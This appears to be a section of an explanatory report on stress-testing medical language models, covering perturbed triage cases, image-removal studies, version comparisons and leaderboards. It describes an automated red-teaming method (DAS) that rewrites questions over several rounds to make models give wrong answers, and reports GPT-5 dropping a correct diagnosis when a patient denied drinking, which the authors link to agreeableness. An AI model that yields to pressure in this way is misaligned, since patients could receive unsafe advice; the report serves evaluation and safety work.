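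The woman in the test case has had burning urination for two days and has no fever. If a tester adds that she teaches at a primary school, the advice should stay the same, and any medically important difference is an error. If the tester instead adds fever and back pain, the woman may have a kidney infection, and a model that repeats its advice for a simple bladder infection has made an error. A model that gave everybody identical advice would pass every test with irrelevant changes, so a tester also needs tests with medically important changes.

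Someone with medical training has to judge whether a change to a case alters the correct advice. In NOHARM, every model did worse on the variants than on the base cases. Specialists had approved the ten variants of each case, so a change in the correct advice probably didn't cause the drop.

When a model's advice changes after a case is altered, chance is hard to rule out as the reason. If the model changes its advice in 5% of cases when a tester repeats the same question, and in 7% when the tester alters the case, most of that 7% is ordinary variation. Testers therefore have to repeat the original case as well, and count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

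### Missing and swapped images

A June 2026 readiness study in *Nature Medicine* tested GPT-5 on medical questions with and without their images. Removing the images from 743 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions lowered its score only from 80.9% to 67.6%. On a smaller set of questions that should be impossible to answer without the image, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with it and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing.

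When the team replaced all the wrong options with other plausible ones, GPT-5's score without images fell to exactly 20%. Most of that excess must therefore have come from clues in the original list of options, which real patients don't supply, rather than from legitimate clues in the patient's history. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it usually declined to answer. Declining is the safe response when the scan is missing, but the marking counted it as failure.

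The team also swapped some images for ones that fitted a different option, so that the right answer changed. GPT-5's score dropped from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Falls of more than 30 points suggest that both models often relied on something other than the image, although the new images may have been somewhat harder to read. Both models date from 2025, and researchers have since rerun the study on newer ones.

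### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice OpenAI's consumer health product gives people about how urgently they need care. Five team members entered the cases by hand between 9 and 11 January 2026, days after the product launched. The study log lists the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini. The paper was online by 23 February, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), so a test can be run and published quickly even without automation.

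The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as blood results and one with only symptoms and history. In each of these 60 texts they varied four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the text included a remark that might sway the judgement of urgency, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Each detail had two settings, which gave 16 combinations per text and 960 answers in total. Because this factorial design includes every combination, all the answers help to estimate the effect of each detail.

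ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect on its choice. This is weak reassurance about race, because the results are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage (advice that is not urgent enough). In borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two levels, the recommended level shifted in 13.3% of answers with the swaying remark and 3.3% without it. But only 3 of the 480 borderline answers were less urgent than the physicians would accept, so the remark seldom led to dangerous advice.

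The study became known for another figure, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The results by illness are more informative:

| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 16 | 5 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

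The 52% is 33 of the 64 answers in the first four rows, which cover two illnesses. Including the last row, which the team added during peer review, lowers the rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which emergencies the team chose. A reviewer also objected in the paper's peer review file that the model was not really "stress tested 960 times" if most of the variations made no difference to its answers. Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote the study, described the pattern more carefully in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), saying that the chatbot got textbook emergencies right but had trouble when it had to judge how long a patient could wait.

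Adding test results to a case sometimes made the advice worse. ChatGPT Health missed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, only when the case included test results, and its explanations cited stable vital signs as reassuring. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, a message about crisis services appeared all 16 times without laboratory results and never with them. The team then added five more such scenarios and found no consistent pattern across all seven, which is just as much a problem in a safety feature.

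### The same cases in another format

The original prompt required a single-letter answer, told the model to use only the information given and ruled out clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 texts in four formats to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four texts behind the 52%, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the texts as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they used the same rewritten texts but required a one-letter answer.

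In every free-text miss, the model recommended that the patient be seen the same day. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so the automated graders assigned these replies to the less urgent level. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Many physicians would probably accept that as a first reply.

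In an earlier experiment with an asthma case that language models had written under a physician's direction, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 correctly sent the patient to the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely, while two Claude models did so every time in both formats.

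The answer format should not matter to a patient's safety, but it changed the measured rate of missed emergencies threefold, so 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss them. Format does not explain all of the results, however. With the original prompt, the six newer models sent the asthma patient whose case included measurements to the emergency department in all 12 runs, whereas ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16. The prompt and the case were the same, so the difference probably lies in the product or its model. The seriousness of ChatGPT Health's failures is open to dispute, because Ramaswamy and colleagues read the measurements as signs of impending respiratory failure, while the physician who audited the replication did not consider the emergency department the only defensible answer.

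The error rates that Ramaswamy and colleagues reported aren't necessarily a lower bound. They also argued that the rates probably were, since real users give messier information, but real users can also answer the model's questions. In the replication, 37% of the free-text answers contained at least one question for the patient. OpenAI similarly told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations with follow-up questions. A fairer test would let the model ask questions and give it scripted answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose.

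### Noise, emotion and contradiction

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, changed cases to resemble the way patients talk. Their test, AI-MASLD, has 240 cases, 40 for each of six changes: irrelevant detail, everyday wording, statements that contradict the medical findings, emotional language, a jumbled order of events, and a different demographic background. They ran it on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model, Qwen3-Max and three smaller Qwen3 models.

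The main measure is the flip rate, the share of initially correct judgements that become wrong after the change. The large models differed most when the change introduced a contradiction. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol but the patient firmly denied drinking, and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. It flipped 9 of its 33 correct judgements on contradictions (27%), compared with 6% for DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards agreeableness, which is plausible, but they did not test it. There were also too few cases to establish which model is more robust. Still, losing a quarter of correct judgements to a patient's denial would be a serious weakness in a clinic.

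Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score by 39% on an index of how well a model extracts relevant information, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 40%. A hospital therefore cannot adjust every model's score by the same amount to account for emotional patients.

Extra medical training also seems to have done harm. The flip rate on contradictions was 27% for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and 50% for its medically trained version. This compares only one pair of small models, but it is a reason to retest a model after such training, even if its exam scores improve.

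Shen and colleagues warn that a low flip rate can be misleading, since a model that extracts little from its input has few conclusions to change. The warning is sound, but it is only weakly supported by their example, a compressed Qwen3 model with a very low flip rate and a poor score on the extraction index. That model initially got 39 of 40 urgency judgements right and kept 38 of them under pressure, which looks like real stability on that task. The index also favours short answers, so wordiness may account for part of the poor score. Testers can guard against false stability by including changes to the case that should alter the advice.

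### Changing what the model reads

A tester can also leave the question alone and change the documents that come with it. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, did this with 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm. Thirty-four models that hospitals can run on their own computers answered every question under six conditions:

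| What came with the question | Correct | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Results of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% |

Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised the rate of high-risk errors by a third. The multi-step search produced more correct answers than the single search but also more high-risk errors, so a hospital comparing the two on accuracy alone would have chosen the more dangerous one.

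Wind and colleagues found that the conditions explained more of the variation in results than the model family, such as Llama or Qwen, did. The conditions accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy and 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family accounted for 9% and 8%. For high-risk errors that a model repeated consistently when asked again, the conditions accounted for 38% of the variation and model family for 17%.

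The choice of model may still matter considerably despite these figures. Two of the six conditions nearly gave the answer away, because whoever wrote the explanations knew the right answers. Across the other four, average accuracy ranged only from 73.5% to 78.1%. The figure for family also leaves out differences between models in the same family, which can range from tiny to very large. About 42% of the variation in accuracy came from something other than condition, family or the combination of the two. The study is better evidence for testing a clinical tool together with its documents, because the same model can be much safer with good documents.

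### Programs that search for failures

Red-teaming means looking for inputs that make a system fail. People used to do this by hand. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), 80 participants produced 376 different prompts. Pan, Jian and colleagues automated the search with a system called DAS in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature Health* as *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2026).

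In the robustness test, DAS starts with a question the model has answered correctly. An attacking program changes the question, for example by adding distracting detail, a misleading cue or a physically impossible measurement. It bases each new change on the model's last reply, for up to five rounds. On MedQA exam questions, 94% of the correct answers became wrong. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. On 192 HealthBench conversations, the six strongest models failed on an average of 76%.

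MCML (2026), a Munich research centre where several of the researchers work, overstated the result when it concluded that high scores on static exams "are an illusion". The attacker gets several attempts and needs to succeed only once. A model that withstood each attempt 57% of the time would still fail in 94% of cases over five independent attempts (1 − 0.57⁵ = 0.94). Most models gave way within three rounds, so they were weaker than this example, but 94% is still not the chance that one awkward detail will mislead them.

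Some of the changes also turned the exam question into a different one. The most effective of these reversed it, so that the model had to pick the treatments that were not the best. A careful model should handle that, but patients rarely ask such questions. The HealthBench result is more relevant to care because it came from a test that used only distraction, misleading cues and impossible values. It is also noisier, since graders and physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a HealthBench criterion.

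### Fixed variants and fresh ones

NOHARM's variants are fixed, so a tester can give the same texts to this year's model and next year's, and physicians need to approve them only once. But fixed texts can leak into training data, and a developer can tune a model to the kinds of change they contain.

DAS writes new changes during each test, so models cannot memorise them in advance. Pan and colleagues also expect the attacker to improve along with the models it tests. This keeps the test hard but makes comparisons over time unreliable. If the failure rate rises from 70% to 80%, the new model may be worse or the new attacker may be better. Even within one test, models get different questions, because DAS starts only from those each model answered correctly and then adapts to its replies. Physicians also cannot approve each change before DAS uses it, so some changes may alter the correct answer.

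Replaying successful attacks on the next model solves only part of the problem, because the program developed them against the old model's weaknesses. A new model with different weaknesses would look safer than it is. It is better to generate a new batch of variants without reference to any model's replies, have physicians check a sample, and run both models on the same batch. This gives a fair comparison on fresh texts, provided that the developer has not withdrawn the old model. Testers can also keep a fixed set for the long-term record.

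### Rare failures and ordinary use

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the triage study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". One of the paper's reviewers had similarly objected that most health questions are not urgent and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. The journal's editors asked for data on actual use. The researchers had none, but replied that the product doesn't turn emergencies away and that even rare failures can cause harm when very many people use it.

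In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that averages hide important failures. They gave 690 difficult scenarios to eleven models and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. However, a model's lowest score is a poor measure of safety because it can depend on a single answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model, never scored below 0.53, but few people would consider it safer. The share of answers below an agreed threshold would be a more stable measure.

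GPT-5 graded the answers, and people reviewed about 10% of them, including all those considered high-risk. The reviewers found that GPT-5 had given too much credit to sympathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step, especially in cases of suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. That finding is more useful than the ranking of the models. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it came second. All the authors work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company.

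Both sides are partly right, because expected harm depends on both how often a situation arises and how often the model fails in it. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, or 3,000 people, describes an emergency that is still developing. If the model missed 50% of these emergencies, 1,500 people would be affected, compared with 150 if it missed 5%. The average quality of all health answers would be almost the same in both cases, so an average over ordinary questions cannot replace a test of emergencies.

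By the same reasoning, some stress tests should count more than others. Patients often deny drinking, leave out measurements or repeat a relative's view that it is nothing serious, so failures under those conditions probably occur in daily use. Hardly any patient changes a question five times until the answer is wrong. Researchers could use real conversations, such as the 3.4 million that volunteers shared for the Rutgers study, to estimate how common each kind of pressure is and weight the failure rates by that estimate.

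## Comparing successive model versions

To find out whether a new version of a model fails less often than the previous one, a hospital can run the same test on both and compare the scores. Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the new version, so testers need careful records and some extra runs to work out why a score changed.

### What testers need to record

Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave 100 textbook cases to ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher typed the cases into the public websites, because clinicians would normally use the models that way. The paper's version names are the labels shown on the screen. Ulutaş and Pekmezci could not see the build number, the hidden instructions, any updates during the study, or whether the service passed some questions to another model. They also withdrew an earlier statement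 that the temperature was 0, because they could not confirm it from their records.

Their candour helps readers, but nobody can repeat the test exactly, because entering the same cases into the same websites could produce answers from different software under the same name.

A tester who uses an API can record much more:

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Dated model version | Nobody can tell which release gave the answers |
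| Alias, if the tester used one | "Latest" may have pointed to two versions during one test |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | A request for brevity can look like a rise in omissions |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | A rerun may vary more than the original for no visible reason |
| Reasoning effort | One version can score differently at "medium" and "high" |
| Tools, such as web search | The model may have looked up a guideline, or the answers to the test |
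| Date and time of each answer | Nobody can match a jump in the score to an update |
| Grader version and prompt | A stricter grader can look like a worse model |

Testers comparing model versions can easily overlook the system prompt. In NOHARM's December 2025 edition, Wu and colleagues used two prompts. "Avoider" told the model to limit itself to five recommendations unless more were necessary and to avoid harm at all costs, while "Maximizer" told it to maximise benefit and minimise harm. Loosening the limit on recommendations improved GPT-5's Safety score but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A tester who has lost the original prompt therefore can't use a standard correction for the difference, because even the direction of the effect varies between models.

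The log should also record how testers accessed the model. For that edition, the team used Stanford's internal gateway for some models and OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to a model's host, for others. A host may run a compressed copy, and compression lowered a model's scores on most of the tests in *Medmarks*.

Testers still need to keep a log when they use a ready-made test. Inspect Evals' *VQA-RAD*, a packaged set of questions about radiology images, runs with one command, but the example command names the model as "gpt-5-nano", without a date. A tester who copies it should also record the exact model version if the service returns it with the answers.

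### Four causes of a changed score

Suppose a model made potentially severe errors in 12% of cases in spring, and its successor does so in 9% in autumn. The new model may be safer, or the difference may be chance. The company may also have altered the service without telling anyone, or the testers may have altered the test. Each explanation calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | Check |
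|---|---|
| Chance variation between runs | Run the same version again on the same day |
| A new model | Run the old and new versions on the same day with the same test |
| An unannounced change to the service | Run the same named version on a later date with the same test |
| A changed test | Run the same version on both editions of the test |

In this example, the tester might rerun the old version in autumn and get 10%. The two models would then differ by only one of the three percentage points. The other two points would have appeared without any new model, so they must come from the service, the test or chance.

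### How much scores vary by chance

A small gain between model versions may partly reflect chance. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), the preprint of the study that removed and swapped medical images, Gu, Fu and colleagues gave several models 175 questions that require looking at an image. GPT-5 got 116 right and the older o3 got 108. When the team shuffled the answer options without changing the medical content, GPT-5 got 124 right, a change as large as the original difference between the two models. Gu and colleagues attribute such shifts partly to randomness.

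In an invented example, a version always makes a severe error in 5 of 100 cases, has a 50% chance of making one in each of another 10, and never makes one in the remaining 85. Its long-run severe error rate is 10%. A single run will nearly always give a rate between 7% and 13%, and two runs of this unchanged version will differ by four or more cases about one time in nine. The average of ten runs will usually be between 9% and 11%.

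Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but often doesn't remove it, because a busy service may process the same question in slightly different ways. Measuring the remaining variation requires repeated runs. Ulutaş and Pekmezci ran each case once per model and say that their study therefore cannot measure variation between responses.

But repeated runs also have a limit. In the December edition of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times with each prompt and reported, for instance, a Restraint score of 70.1% for o3 mini, with a margin of only 0.07 points. A margin that narrow can only reflect how closely the runs agreed. A hospital wants to know how o3 mini would do on another 100 cases, and the margin is almost useless for estimating that.

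The July 2026 edition calculates its margins of error by resampling whole cases. Software draws cases at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score using every version of each case drawn. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which cases are in the benchmark.

### How many cases a comparison needs

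Suppose an old version makes a severe error in 14 of 100 cases and its successor in 10. The totals show a drop of 4 cases, but not how individual results changed. Perhaps 8 cases improved and 4 got worse, while the other 88 had the same result both times.

Only the 12 cases that changed tell us anything about which version is better. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 12 would be as likely to improve as to worsen, like a coin toss. The exact paired test adds up the probability of a split of 8 to 4 or anything more lopsided, in either direction:

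p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495) ÷ 4,096 = 0.39

Two equally safe versions would produce a split at least this uneven 39% of the time. With 12 changed cases, the p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the split were 10 to 2 (p = 0.04) or more uneven.

This result also does not show that the versions are equally safe. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points in favour of the new version to about 3 points against it. A clinic that read "no significant difference" as "no difference" could adopt a version that makes severe errors in about 3 more of every 100 similar patients.

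If 8% of cases truly improve and 4% get worse, a tester needs about 590 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 4% improve and 2% get worse, the tester needs nearly 1,200. Most benchmarks in which physicians have rated each action are much smaller than this.

Rare errors are even harder to compare between versions. A version with a true severe-error rate of 3% would still get through 100 cases without a severe error about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048), so a clean result in 100 cases doesn't rule out a rate near 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 cases without a severe error, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

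Ulutaş and Pekmezci's results show the same problem in real data. Two physicians flagged clearly unsafe or guideline-discordant advice in 2 of ChatGPT's 100 answers, 4 of Gemini's and 5 of DeepSeek's. The margin of error runs from 0.2% to 7% for ChatGPT and from 1.6% to 11.3% for DeepSeek. A buyer therefore has no good reason, from these counts, to prefer one model over another on safety.

The study also included 500 multiple-choice questions, of which the models got 480, 475 and 470 right. By the time the paper was under revision, the archive no longer held the record of which questions each model had answered correctly, so a paired test was impossible. Testers should keep the result for every case, since nobody can reconstruct a split of 8 to 4 from totals of 14 and 10.

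### Why more variants of each case help so little

NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but results from the eleven versions of each case are strongly correlated, so the tasks carry only as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. The benchmark is therefore less able to detect small differences between model versions than one with 1,100 independent tasks.

Writing more variants of each case would hardly make the comparison between model versions more precise. However many variants are added, the number of independent cases that 100 base cases are equivalent to can't exceed 100 divided by the correlation. The estimated correlation ranges from 0.5 to 0.85, which gives limits of 200 and 118 respectively. NOHARM, with ten variants per case, is already close to the limit. Variants are still useful for testing whether irrelevant details change a model's advice, but greater precision requires new patients.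 If the differences between two model versions are as strongly correlated as the results themselves, matching the 590 independent cases in the example above would take between 320 and about 510 base cases, with eleven versions of each case.

New base cases are expensive because physicians have to rate about 40 possible actions for each. This is probably the main reason benchmarks grow by adding variants.

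### Changes to the service

Companies announce some changes to their models. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant had made ChatGPT better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. A tester who had run a set of emergency cases in the preceding weeks could rerun them to check this claim. If a company doesn't announce a change, testers can detect it only with a test they were already running.

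*A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a test in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks leading models the same questions every day and keeps the answers. One of the test's five criteria is consistency, meaning that a model gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026 and covers ten weeks of answers to 22 questions. Full Fact staff marked the answers by hand.

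Most answers were reliable, but Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model abandoned a coherent answer. It also found chatbots presenting outdated figures or policies as current. The questions concern civic matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, so the results are not evidence about medical advice, but the design would work just as well for medical questions.

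Daily answers help to distinguish chance errors from a change in the service because the two produce different patterns. A model that gives a wrong answer 10% of the time will be wrong on about 7 of 70 days, scattered across the period. Chance would put all seven errors on consecutive days less than once in 100,000 times, so if that happens, something in the service probably changed at the start of that week and changed back at the end.

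One answer a day is too few to detect a small change quickly. A clinic could instead pick 20 important cases and submit each one to the model five times a night. Suppose 5 of these 100 answers normally contain an error. If the clinic investigates whenever 13 or more answers contain errors, chance will cause a false alarm about once every two years, assuming the answers are independent. A change that raised the true error rate to 15% would set off the alarm on about three nights in four.

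A model's answer should change when a medical guideline does, so consistency between versions is not always desirable. Someone with medical training has to read the old and new answers before calling a change a fault.

### The app and the API

Automated tests use a model's API, while most doctors and patients use an app or website. The company may give the app different hidden instructions, a different search tool or a memory of earlier conversations, and may update the app and the API on different days. API scores are a reliable guide to the app's performance only if someone has compared results from both.

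Wu and colleagues typed NOHARM's base cases into clinical products by hand. The lower scores from these manual tests could reflect a difference between app and API, or just the earlier test dates. The team calls the tests exploratory and warns that they may underestimate the products' current performance.

Chance is also hard to rule out, because with only four products, all the differences would go in the same direction one time in eight by chance alone.

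For a fair comparison, testers would send the same cases to the app and the API several times, on the same days and in random order. Ulutaş and Pekmezci similarly randomised the order in which the three models received each case, so that an update halfway through the study would not affect only one model's results. Manual entry is slow, but typing in 50 cases twice would be enough to detect a large gap between the two, and testers would need to repeat this only when the vendor changed the app.

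### NOHARM's two editions

A benchmark's authors have good reasons to improve it, but every improvement makes the old scores harder to use. The December 2025 and July 2026 editions of NOHARM both have 100 base cases, 4,249 possible actions and 12,747 physician ratings, so a reader might well plot their results on one graph. Much else differs:

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 cases | 100 cases and 1,000 variants |
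| Prompts | "Maximizer" and "Avoider", usually averaged | No special prompt, or a request for a complete plan in 200 or 500 words |
| Weights for mild, moderate and severe errors | 1, 5, 25 | 1, 8, 24 |
| Main score | Harmonic mean of Safety, Completeness and Restraint | F1, from weighted precision and recall |
| Clinical tools tested by API | 2 | 4 |
| Severe errors when recommending nothing | About 29% of cases | 37% of cases |

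The last row is the most informative because the respondent that recommends nothing is the same in every season. New models cannot affect its result, and neither can the autograder, since there is no plan to grade. The weights are irrelevant to a count of cases with a severe error. The new variants should make no difference either, because specialists chose changes that leave the right advice the same, so inaction is as dangerous in the ten variants as in their base case. The rise from about 29% to 37% therefore means that inaction went from safe to a severe error in roughly eight of the 100 base cases.

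The definition of the respondent changed slightly between December and July. The December version, "No Intervention", recommended reassurance without tests or treatment, while the July version, "Do Nothing", recommends nothing at all. This change is unlikely to explain the rise in the rate. Reassurance could have lowered the December rate only if physicians had unanimously considered it vital in about eight cases, which is hard to believe because these patients' doctors had asked a specialist for help. When a patient is seriously ill, reassurance is more likely to count as an additional error, so removing it should have lowered the rate if it had any effect.

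The more likely causes are edits to the cases or ratings, or a different rule for combining three ratings into one severity level. Either way, the same conduct now counts as severely harmful more often than before, so the two sets of severe-error rates cannot be treated as one trend.

Dividing each rate by the rate for doing nothing would not fix the comparison. A model with severe errors in 11% of cases in both editions would drop from 38% of the do-nothing rate to 30%. Whether this drop reflected an improvement would depend on how the model handled the eight cases that had changed status, which the ratio does not show.

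Joining the results of the two editions into a single trend could be misleading, as OpenAI's models show. In December, these models tended to make few recommendations, and their median scores for Safety and Completeness were lower than those of other companies' models. In July, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 had lower rates of severe error than any of the other general models. OpenAI may have made its models much safer in the meantime, but the July edition also dropped the prompt that discouraged long lists of recommendations. That prompt had held back GPT-5 in particular. The headline results don't show how much each change contributed.

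In both editions, every model had a lower rate of potential harm than the respondent that recommends nothing. Comparisons within one edition remain valid because all the systems were given the same test.

### Keeping old models and old cases

The simplest remedy is to rerun old models whenever the test changes. Wu and colleagues did this to some extent in the July edition, testing 45 language models, including earlier generations, so that readers could follow progress on a single scale. Any trend is best drawn from the July scores alone, without the December ones.

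The researchers who reran the readiness study on newer models first retested the old ones. The newer models scored 79 out of 100, against 69 for the old. Without the retest, part of the ten-point gain could have come from an updated service or a small change in the marking. The gain also fits the original preprint, in which newer models did somewhat better even after Gu and colleagues had removed the usual shortcuts. The higher score doesn't show that the newer models have stopped using shortcuts, since a model can improve its score while still guessing from the text.

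Developers eventually withdraw old commercial models. Testers can prepare by running each new version alongside its predecessor while both are available, which links the versions in a chain. Each link adds some error, so a comparison across five links is much less certain than one between neighbouring versions.

Models with downloadable weights make better permanent controls. A tester can keep a copy of DeepSeek R1 or MedGemma on the hospital's own computers and run it with every edition. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, the test or the grader has changed. This control cannot detect changes in a commercial service, so the tester still needs to run that service regularly.

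Benchmark authors can also keep a set of cases unchanged between editions and publish the scores on that set separately. Examination boards similarly reuse some questions to compare candidates from different years. The shared cases are useful only if their prompts, ratings and scoring rules also stay the same. If only the scoring has changed, however, the authors can simply rescore stored answers under the new rules, as they would after replacing a grader. NOHARM's base cases appear to be largely the same in both editions, so rescoring the December answers under the July rules would probably explain most of the difference between the editions.

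### Setting the rules before the results arrive

A hospital deciding whether to upgrade to a new version of its model should choose the main measure, the prompt, the number of runs and the acceptable result before it sees any scores. NOHARM alone includes a severe-error rate, F1, precision and recall, each under three prompt conditions. With so many figures, at least one will usually favour the new version, and a team that wants to upgrade could pick that figure afterwards to justify its decision.

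A rule that blocks a new version only if it is significantly worse will block almost nothing in a small test. Suppose the new version really is more dangerous, doing worse on 8% of cases and better on 4%. In a test of 100 cases, the exact paired test would detect this only about one time in eight, and the rule would otherwise approve the more dangerous version.

Under a safer rule, the hospital decides how much worse a new version could be and still be acceptable, say 2 percentage points, and upgrades only if the margin of error rules out a larger decline. In the earlier example with 8 improved cases and 4 worse ones, the new version made fewer severe errors but might still be almost 3 points worse, so it would fail this rule. The hospital would then keep the old version and test more cases.

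This rule can delay the release of a better version, leaving patients with the worse one's advice while testing continues. With only 100 cases, many good versions would fail. A hospital with a small test may reasonably accept a wider limit, but it should set that limit openly and in advance. It should also correct for the number of comparisons, as Wu and colleagues do. A team that checks 20 types of case separately at the 5% level should expect an average of one false alarm per release even when nothing has changed.

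A physician should read the cases that got worse, whatever statistical rule the hospital uses. Reading four plans takes perhaps 20 minutes. If the old version recommended same-day steroids for suspected giant cell arteritis in all ten runs and the new version did so in none, chance is not a credible explanation. The hospital has found a dangerous change in that case, whatever the p-value for the whole test.

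A hospital that calls a dated model version through an API can keep using it until the developer withdraws it, but one that buys a clinical tool gets whatever version the vendor installs. The buyer can ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of each change and to make both versions available for testing for a period. Without such a contract, the hospital may first learn of a new version when its doctors start getting different answers.

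## Public leaderboards: access, leaked test cases and independence

A hospital that cannot test a clinical tool itself can look up the tool's score on a public leaderboard, where an outside group runs the same test on many systems and posts the results. MAST, the leaderboard that hosts NOHARM, illustrates how this kind of ongoing test works and its drawbacks.

### How MAST runs a test

A company that wants a score gives the ARISE Network an endpoint (a web address where software can send questions to the product) and a token that works like a password. The company first runs a short program to check whether the endpoint returns readable answers to sample cases. Once ARISE has reviewed the registration, its software sends every case with a standard prompt and waits up to 300 seconds for each reply. The endpoint must stay available for at least 72 hours and handle five to ten requests at a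 time. ARISE saves the replies but not the token, and its staff review the results before posting them.

The company chooses which model answers requests sent to the endpoint. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence's default model, Osler, answers in under five seconds, while another of its models, Sackett, gives more extensive answers. A company with several models could submit a slow, thorough one for testing while most doctors used a faster one, and a 300-second limit would allow this. A leaderboard therefore needs to name the exact product and setting used to produce each score.

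ARISE estimates that a full run of a large model costs $125 to $400 in model fees, or more if the model reasons at length. The cases and prompts total about 1.5 million tokens and the replies 3 million to 18 million, so most of the variation in cost comes from how much the model writes. A university department could afford to test several models every month at that price.

But the fees are a small part of the cost. NOHARM is based on 12,747 physician ratings. If each took one minute, the panel spent about 212 hours rating. At $150 an hour, that would cost almost $32,000, as much as 80 of the most expensive runs. This excludes physicians' work on the cases, the variants and the validation of the grader.

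An answer key also needs maintenance. Running 20 models on MedSafe-Dx, a test from the Canadian clinical software company Cortico, cost $188.36, according to the company's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*. But clinical advisers found that the test's first answer key often disagreed with other medical references. After reviewing the literature, Cortico judged that about two thirds of the answers it had penalised were safe. It then wrote new rules, froze them and tested them on new cases against criteria set in advance. The first round failed, and the second met five of the six criteria. Without this work, Cortico could have kept testing new models at low cost while reporting safe answers as errors.

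### Open cases or private ones

NYU Langone's comparison of general models with two clinical tools drew complaints about both its public and its private questions. OpenEvidence objected to the public ones because models may have trained on them. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that UpToDate called the sample "limited, non-reproducible". The team had published its rubric but only some of the 100 private questions.

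Both complaints have some merit, but a tester can't fully satisfy both with the same cases. Outsiders can check a public case for mistakes and rerun it, but companies can also train their models on it. A private case is harder to train on, but readers have to trust that it is fair.

In the dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergencies, critics could check the result only because the researchers had published the test cases. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes these critics, who reran the test, let the model reply naturally, and found that it asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases.

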